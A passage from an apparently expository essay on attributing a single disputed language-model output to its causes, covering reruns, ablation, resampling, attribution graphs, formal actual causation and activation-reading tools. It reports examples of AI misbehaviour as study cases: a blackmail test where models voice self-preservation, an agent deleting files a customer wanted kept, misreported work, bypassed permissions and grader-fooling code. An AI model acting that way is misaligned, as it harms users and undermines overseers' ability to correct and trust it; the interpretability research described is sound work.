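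Text length also affects what a circuit can describe. ACDC, as Makou and colleagues used it, makes one decision about each edge and applies it at every position in the text. This may lose little information in a fixed sentence. But in a long transcript, the same head might read a file name at one point and a user's prohibition at another, and a single decision about its edges would not distinguish the two functions.

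Choosing a comparison prompt is another difficulty. In the Mary-and-John sentences, changing one name reverses the right answer and leaves everything else the same. If an agent deletes a customer's files after 40 steps, it may be unclear which word to change, and any change near the start could lead to a different series of actions. There is also no obvious pair of tokens whose logits measure the decision. The agent may have committed to deleting the files in a plan it wrote many steps earlier, so choosing which token to explain already involves a judgement about the cause.

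Circuit researchers also tend to study what models do correctly. Franco and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly, and Rai and colleagues used only tasks on which a model was reasonably accurate. Both choices make sense for finding out how a model does something, but most outputs that reach an investigator are failures. A group of successful prompts may be the wrong reference class for a failure, even when all the prompts have the same form.

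## Testing the mechanism on the output itself

An average is evidence about a disputed output only because it comes from similar cases. With a language model, an investigator can often avoid relying on those cases by rerunning the disputed one with one thing changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient. A rerun isn't always conclusive, though, because the model can sometimes produce the same output without the component that produced it the first time.

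### What a rerun needs

Reproducing an output exactly requires the same weights, context, sampler settings, random seed and numerical environment. The provider may have updated the weights since the incident. An agent's context includes the system prompt, retrieved documents and every tool result, as well as the user's request.

The numerical environment is easy to overlook. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model writes, and then everything after it.

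*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that records the messages between AI agents and replays them after an incident. Its exact replays require fixed weights, fixed tool versions and a simulated environment with a known seed. They also run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Servers normally process several requests together, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Du and Chen warn that this makes replays inexact even in serving modes meant to prevent the problem.

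Many deployed systems won't meet these conditions. For models that a provider hosts, Du and Chen repeat the replay many times. They report a confidence interval for how much the change lowered the risk of the outcome, and a score for how closely the replays followed the recorded actions. This is weaker evidence than an exact replay, but it still concerns the disputed context itself. An investigator without access to the weights can edit the prompt or resample, but can't ablate components of the model.

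Before changing anything, she should rerun the case as it was several times. If the disputed output comes back only one time in ten, its absence after a single ablated run is very weak evidence that the ablation had an effect.

### Ablating, editing and resampling

The investigator can test a suspected attention head on the firm's record in which GPT-2 small wrote "John" instead of "Mary". She first reruns the record unchanged to check that "John" still gets the higher logit. She then ablates the head, or patches in its output from a similar record that the model gets right, and compares the logits of the two names. Finally, she does the same with several heads that she doesn't suspect, as a control. If ablating almost any head turns "John" into "Mary", the two logits were already close and the suspected head is not special.

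Editing the prompt is simpler and doesn't require access to the weights. She could delete the second mention of "Mary" to see whether the error disappears, then delete another phrase of similar length as a control. This can show which part of the prompt mattered, but not which components responded to it.

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the result also depends on when the edit takes effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the question, kept the first part of the reasoning and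 let the model finish from there.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was kept, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. An investigator who deleted the hint but left the reasoning in place could therefore wrongly conclude that the hint had not affected the answer.

Resampling tests the reasoning itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a model's reasoning just before a sentence S and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after S. They set aside continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning, because these don't show what happens without S. The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

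importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer, S replaced) ‖ p(answer, S kept) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the two rates are more useful than the divergence. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in 88 of 100 continuations that keep a certain sentence of its plan, and in 12 of 100 that replace it. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is then (0.88 − 0.12) / 0.88, or 0.86. Each rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. All 200 continuations share the disputed run's transcript up to that sentence, so the reference class for these statistics contains only this case.

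Which sentences in a model's reasoning appear important depends on how researchers measure their effect. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 pieces of reasoning about difficult maths problems. Sentences that carried out calculations made the most difference when the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer immediately, but sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more when they let it continue. The model may have been bound to do the calculations once it had settled on a plan.

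They also tried blocking all later attention to a sentence, which measures its direct effect on the text that follows. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). Part of the disagreement reflects a real difference in what the methods measure, since resampling includes indirect effects. An investigator should expect the two methods to pick out different sentences fairly often.

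A sentence that she removes can also come back in other words. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. They took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and counted how many times they had to replace a sentence before its content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They call this number resilience. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four replacements, and removing their content entirely had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. Someone who only read the transcripts might well have thought self-preservation was the motive.

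The replacement text matters too. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. When they resampled the model from that point, sentences it produced with the same meaning had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So an edit's lack of effect is weak evidence if the model would never have written the inserted text.

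Du and Chen apply the same idea to groups of agents by removing a message and replaying what followed. On a benchmark they cite, the best methods that use a language model to judge the log named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2%. In groups of agents solving maths problems, their own system had about a third of the error of such judges. The replays cover only influence that passes through recorded messages, so they can miss an instruction that reached an agent another way.

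### This output rather than which?

The question "Why did the model write 'John'?" is incomplete unless it specifies an alternative to "John". The table shows an invented case with only three possible tokens and a temperature of 1.

| | Normal run | Head A off | Head B off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "John" | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Logit of "Mary" | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Logit of "the" | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
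| Probability of "John" | 72% | 67% | 37% |

Head A raises both names equally, so it helps explain why the model wrote a name instead of "the", but not why the name was "John". Head B does help explain that, because switching it off puts "Mary" ahead.

The metric can hide this distinction. Head A looks twice as important as head B if we measure only the logit of "John", but it has no effect on the logit of "John" minus that of "Mary". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers can use the logit of a single token when there is no obvious alternative to compare it with. An agent's output often has no obvious alternative, so an investigator may explain why the agent wrote anything of that kind when the customer wanted to know why it chose those files.

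For longer outputs, she also has to decide what counts as the same outcome. Du and Chen let the operator declare the outcome as a condition that is true or false of the recorded state of the world or of the work produced. "The agent deleted a file" and "the agent deleted a file that the customer had told it to keep" are different conditions, and an ablation might prevent only the second.

The replacement value in an ablation also determines what the original activation is contrasted with. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Replacing both activations with their averages puts them at the centre of the circle, a state the model never enters by itself, so the output may change because that state is unnatural. Patching in values from a similar record avoids this problem. Replacing activations with zero makes sense mainly for units that are normally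 off, as many features are.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can use an ablation to test a component only after they have identified it as a candidate. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a way of finding candidate components on a single prompt, called an attribution graph.

The researchers first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the MLP blocks with these features produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

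To study one prompt, they make two corrections. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. This produces a local replacement model, in which the strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input. A pruning step then removes most of the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.

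The local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, but this match is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms guarantee the match. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes these terms as absorbing whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match also holds only for the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, since another prompt would need different error terms.

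Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The replacement score counts only influence that passes from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The completeness score is less strict because it counts each important part of the graph whose immediate inputs are features, even if errors affect those inputs. One of the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80.

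The better evidence comes from interventions in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the "say a capital" features made it write words that weren't capitals. The first result explains why the model wrote "Austin" instead of another capital, and the second explains why it wrote a capital at all. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt, the model wrote "Sacramento".

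This is strong evidence about that prompt, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to predict "Sacramento". It doesn't quite test necessity, because the researchers suppressed a feature by pushing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a bigger change than removing it. Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic, since the method holds activity in the layers before the end of the intervention at the values the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output.

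Over a larger set of tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that the local replacement model predicted the effect of a change fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew over further layers, so an investigator should trust a short path more than a long one.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Their published examples come from the successes. The known failures also cause problems for incident work. On a request for malware written in scrambled text, error terms made up nearly all of the graph for the scrambled words, so nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model had picked the option marked as correct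 but not how it had identified that option, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, which can hide why a model invented an answer. The reason may be that a "can't answer" feature was inactive when it should have been active.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made graphs available for models with public weights. *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training a transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight GPUs, so the computation is manageable for small models.

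However, the transcoder has to fit the exact version of the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes changing a single fact in a model's weights and then reusing the old transcoder. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but barely changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the transcoder further on general text didn't fix the problem. A transcoder from before an update may therefore fail on the behaviour that the update changed, which is often the behaviour under investigation. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so anyone looking only at that score could miss the problem.

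### Tracing from a single run

Franco and colleagues used a method called ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for each prompt. The method addresses why a head attended to one word and not another, which attribution graphs leave out. It needs one ordinary run of the model, with no patching, comparison prompt or replacement model.

ACC++ starts with a head that affects the output directly and a pair of words the head connected. It splits the vector at each of those words into contributions from earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions the head is sensitive to. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them in order until the attention falls below a threshold. It then does the same for the heads that sent the signals. In GPT-2 small, the resulting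 graphs for the Mary-and-John sentences had 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

ACC++ tests what causes a head's attention. A signal qualifies if the head would have stopped attending without it, but another head might still have produced the same word. Franco and colleagues ablated some of these signals and often found an effect on the model's performance. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about the task rather than about one disputed output. ACC++ is therefore better at finding possible causes of an output than at confirming them, and the rerun is still needed to see what happens to the output.

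### When removing a cause changes nothing

All of these tests remove something and check whether the output changes. Mueller argues that this approach systematically misses some causes. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time would wrongly suggest that neither broke the bottle. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome.

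In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would have produced if the first had not. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Mueller classes both the backup name movers in GPT-2 small and the "Hydra effect" as preemption. Both are cases of what interpretability researchers call self-repair, in which a network makes up for a part that researchers have removed.

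Simultaneous overdetermination is the less well documented of the two problems. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one has at least a small effect. That effect can be tiny if the next step's response levels off as its input grows. Suppose either of two neurons alone can raise a third nearly to its maximum. Removing just one barely changes the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might discard both as unimportant.

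Following a chain of causes doesn't solve the problem, because each event in the chain can depend counterfactually on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. An investigator who confirms every link of a circuit by ablation therefore still has to test whether the output depends on the first component.

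Suppose either of two attention heads, A or B, is enough on its own to make the model write "John" where it should have written "Mary". B may act alongside A in every run, or it may be a backup that becomes active only when A is off.

| What the investigator does | Output | B, if both heads act | B, if it is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "John" | active | silent |
| Switches off A | "John" | active | active |
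| Switches off B | "John" | off | off |
| Switches off both | "Mary" | off | off |

If she tests one head at a time, she will conclude that neither matters. Testing them together shows that at least one of them does. But the outputs are the same whether or not B contributed to the error, so she needs B's activity from the unaltered run to find out.

She can also switch off A while holding B at its original value. If B is a backup, it stays inactive and the model writes "Mary", which shows that A produced the error. If both heads normally act, B stays active and the model still writes "John".

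### What counts as an actual cause

That last experiment is close to a formal definition. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have proposed several definitions of an "actual cause", meaning a cause of one particular event. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use the latest version, which Halpern published in 2015. In words, a factor or set of factors caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

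- The factors and the outcome both actually occurred.
- The outcome would have been different if the factors had been different, possibly while some other things were held at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If B is a backup, A is an actual cause by itself, because the output changes when we turn A off and keep B inactive. B's inactivity isn't a cause, because the output would still be "John" if B were active. If both heads are active, neither is a cause by itself, because turning one off leaves the other active and the output unchanged. The two heads together are a cause, and each is part of it.

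Halpern and Pearl's original definition, set out in *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), is more permissive because it lets the investigator set other factors to values they didn't actually have. She could imagine B off, see that A then makes the difference, and call A a cause in its own right. The facts about the model are the same under both definitions, which differ only in what counts as a cause.

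Legal theorists have an older test for such cases, called NESS, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. If both heads act, head A and the rest of the model without head B form a sufficient set, and removing A would make that set insufficient. The same is true of B, so both are causes. If B is a silent backup, only A is a cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the same idea as the philosophy behind Halpern and Pearl's definitions, but reports that some authors would rather accept several notions of actual cause than search for a single one.

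Formal definitions of causation can disagree when causes vary in strength. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under NESS, Jane is not a cause, because every sufficient set that includes her half dose also includes Julie's full dose, which is enough on its own. Under Halpern and Pearl's first two definitions, Jane is a cause. Under the latest definition, the answer depends on what else Julie could have done. Jane is not a cause if Julie could have given nothing, but she is part of the cause if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, even though Jane's own action is the same in both cases.

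Ablation can produce this result. Suppose the model writes "John" whenever heads A and B contribute at least 1 in total, and that A contributes 0.5 and B contributes 1. Zero ablation of B leaves 0.5, so the model writes "Mary", and B alone is the cause. But if B's average contribution is 0.5, mean ablation of B leaves a total of 1, and the model still writes "John". The output then changes only if the investigator also removes A, so A counts as part of the cause under mean ablation but not under zero ablation.

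Lawyers developed tests like NESS because, under the ordinary "but for" test, two people who each gave a victim a lethal dose would both escape responsibility. Du and Chen built their system partly for such cases. It first discards actions whose effects never reached the outcome, including silent backups. It then grades each cause as one divided by the total number of factors changed or held fixed. Two agents who each did enough to cause the harm get one half each, but the grades aren't shares and needn't add up to one. Du and Chen prove that their test agrees with NESS whenever adding a cause can never prevent the outcome, a condition that attention heads may well violate.

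A court has to know which of two people gave the poison, but two heads in the same model belong to the same company, so compensation is unlikely to depend on which head caused the error. The distinction matters more for the repair, because a developer who removes only head A will find that the error comes back through head B.

### Computing the answer

The definition is hard to apply to a whole network because someone has to search for the right things to hold fixed. Strobel and colleagues, who look for causes among a network's inputs, can find every minimal cause in models of up to 28 variables within three minutes, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Stopping at the first cause is also risky, since 68.7% of the predictions they examined had more than one.

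*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. It illustrates the problem with a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. A simple "but for" test therefore finds no cause. Under Halpern's definition, her gender was the cause, because the definition holds fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, and a man who hadn't failed one would have got the loan.

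Under Halpern's definition, a factor is a cause if holding some set of facts fixed reveals that the outcome depends on it. Urbaniak and colleagues draw many such sets at random. For each set, they check whether changing the factor would have changed the outcome, and whether the outcome would have persisted if the factor had stayed the same. They average the results to give each factor a score instead of a yes or no. Under conditions they specify, the true score is above zero exactly when Halpern's definition counts the factor as a cause. In tests on simple cases, including overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the definition on all ten checks.

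The method's main weakness is that random sampling can miss a dependence that only a rare combination reveals. The scores also depend on which combinations the analyst makes likely. The method requires a causal model that can simulate interventions, which is a serious obstacle for banks and hospitals. For attention heads, the network could serve as its own causal model, which makes the approach promising for single outputs. But a small sample would probably miss a backup that appears only after several other heads are turned off.

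Mueller suggests some precautions that take less work. An investigator can ablate the components she has already found and look for others that then become important. She can also inject a component's activity into a run where that component is inactive, as in denoising. Either head in the example would pass this test.

### What the averages still contribute

Testing every combination of attention heads is infeasible, even for one short prompt. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test, but about 481 million groups of five. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form only 325 pairs and 65,780 groups of five.

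The population-level finding helps her decide where to start and which backups to expect. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by ablating the ordinary ones across many sentences. If she didn't know about the backups, she might switch off the name movers in the disputed run, see "John" remain and conclude that the name movers weren't responsible. Instead, she can switch off the backups too, and check the recorded activations to see whether the backups were already contributing. She also needs data from other prompts to choose a sensible value for mean ablation and to recognise when a head's activity was unusual.

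A list of heads drawn from averages can still be wrong for a single output. The circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduces few of the model's mistakes, and the disputed record is a mistake. If she switches off all 26 heads in the circuit and "John" still scores higher than "Mary", she will have to widen the search to the other 118 heads and the MLP blocks.

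## What an active feature says about the cause of an output

An investigator with 118 attention heads still to check may prefer to look at features, because each one has a label in English. A label is a population-level finding that summarises the texts on which the feature was most active. If a feature labelled "deception" was active just before an agent misreported its work, the label seems to explain the misreport, even though the disputed transcript was probably not among those texts.

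### Where labels come from

Most features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An autoencoder is a network that learns to turn its input into a code and the code back into the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty that discourages it from using more than a few parts of the code at a time. An SAE trained on a model's activations therefore learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, which are the features. Apart from this penalty, training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a feature need not have a meaning that anyone could name.

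A person or a language model labels the feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activated it most and writing down what they share. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) includes a labelling prompt that asks for "one concise, general pattern shared by the activating contexts" in at most 30 words, and a second prompt that tests the label by asking which four of eight texts should activate the feature. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can do well on this kind of test but fail on different data if it describes something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to.

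The choice of comparison texts can also make the test too easy. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a "search" feature, from an SAE variant, that was active on words such as "searching" and "quest" but inactive on nearby instances of the same words. The scoring did not detect this because its inactive examples were random texts, few of which would have been about searching. According to *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), some features with convincing top examples become inactive when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept was absent.

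### Three steps from activity to cause

An explanation based on a feature usually takes three steps, and each can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The feature labelled "deception" was active here. | The label does not fit this context. |
| So the model represented its own conduct as deceptive. | The model was only processing a text about deception. |
| So deception drove the output. | The model represented deception but did not use it. |

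A feature studied at OpenAI shows how a label can mislead. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing had GPT-5 describe the texts that activated the feature most, and it called them long political arguments. When they used the feature to steer a model, GPT-5 described the results as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The feature also strongly affected whether a model gave harmful answers. An investigator who had only the first description might have dismissed the feature as irrelevant to a reply about someone's health.

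Even a label that fits may reflect only the subject of the conversation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. As a control, they applied their tool to 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. In those two conversations, the model had good reason to represent the idea of a test even if it didn't believe it was in one.

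A concept can be present in a model's activations without causing the output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a point in training when it did worse than chance on prompts with a repeated name. A direction in the model's activations distinguished repeated names from new ones. If that direction had caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230.

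*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction in a Llama model that tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Steering towards levels of uncertainty that spanned 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy) changed the model's actual uncertainty by only 0.04 nats in chats. But steering the model's representation of surprise had about as much effect as expected.

These failures seem common enough that researchers should measure whether a model uses a feature separately from whether the feature is present. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each feature on how well its activity matches a concept and on how well its effect on the output matches that concept. Features that scored well only on the first measure were relatively poor at steering. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between presence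 and use depends on the model. In Qwen3 14B, a simple calculation could often recover a word's broader category from the activations, but changing the corresponding direction gave little control over the model's predictions.

### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer tools don't need a fixed list of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one on a model that had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers included both the secret word and the model's aim.

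An oracle may only be reconstructing the text from the activations, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a test for this, in which one model reconstructs the text from the activations and a second model answers the question from that text alone. If the second model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's answers give no evidence of anything beyond the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that an oracle could build a false answer around the question.

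A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without being asked a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

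FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean vector)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached values between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. They first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, because without that training the verbaliser produced nonsense.

Text inversion doesn't explain everything a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The verbaliser produced a different answer for each version even though the activations came from the same text, so the difference must have come from the models.

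However, the training only requires a description to identify the vector, as Šekrst and Geld object, and a false description can do that. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives an extreme case. An NLA that began its training on implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

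Ordinary NLAs also confabulate, producing plausible but false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked claims from four publicly released NLAs against the source texts. The texts contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the NLA. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. When the researchers trained their own NLAs, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved.

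These percentages probably overstate the problem for an investigator. If the NLA correctly described a suspicion the model hadn't voiced, that claim would still count as unsupported because the suspicion doesn't appear in the text. The descriptions also contained a lot of information, since a judge who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. That is a sensible way to find leads, but a recurring theme may just be the topic of the conversation.

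### CHIVE

The obvious test of these tools is whether they help someone predict what would have changed the output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It draws 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it, each time editing the prompt, drawing new responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

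In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. If those rates are accurate, the probability that the original names were necessary for a given error is at least 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96. Like the resampling experiments, this result is already evidence about a particular case.

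The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false only if it changed the rate by at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Other predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. They could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would be close to running the experiment.

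The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

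No tool beat the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with a smaller target model, with a reasoning model, and with more calls to the tools. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

The predictors did use the readings. In one case, Gemma was explaining code that a user had recovered with a decompiler, and it wrongly described a snippet as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but never decompilers. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would say the same thing if it were shown the snippet alone.

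In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer.

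Gains and losses like these roughly cancelled out. The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% on the false claims but lowered it from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the readings describe the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but not the relation between them. A judge found an explicit statement of cause in the NLA's output for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did matter. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Such a clue would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61% for someone who knew nothing else, but adding the clues to the transcript barely changed the predictions.

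This also helps explain why the same tools do well at finding secrets that researchers have trained into a model. A secret word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often a phrase in the prompt, so finding it in the activations isn't surprising.

The tools can be defended as a way to suggest hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them, but results from Karvonen and colleagues cast doubt on how much NLAs added in the four published cases where they had reportedly done this. The researchers gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. The cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, four cases are few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

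CHIVE is limited in what it can establish. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in a blog post that most of the behaviours it tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. The task is also a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, while developers mostly rely on these tools when no clean test exists. Many of the developers' claims are about what a model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour.

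Such claims often imply a counterfactual anyway. Saying that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most. That seems right for tools that only read activations, but CHIVE tested neither interventions on features nor the attribution graphs that researchers check with such interventions.

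Better training may not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and asked a judge to predict the result from an NLA's description of the model's activations. Their improved NLA made fewer false claims and did better on most other tests, but it did not improve the judge's predictions on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactuals. This would be unsurprising, because an activation comes from a single run, while the effect of the mark is the difference between that run and one without it.

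### Selecting features by estimated effect

OpenAI's latent attribution is a way to look for causes from the start. Researchers there had previously compared a model before and after a harmful round of training and picked the features whose activity had changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a response that the model actually gave. For a feature with direction d, the estimate at one token of the prompt is

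δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at that token, and ā is its average over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the response's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, changes as the activation changes. The formula approximates how much the loss would rise if someone replaced the feature's activity with its average.

Suppose a feature's activity is 3, its average is 1 and g · d is −0.5. Then δ is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so ablating the feature should reduce the response's probability to about 37% of its original value. A feature with an activity of 9 and a gradient of zero scores 0, even though it would rank first by activity.

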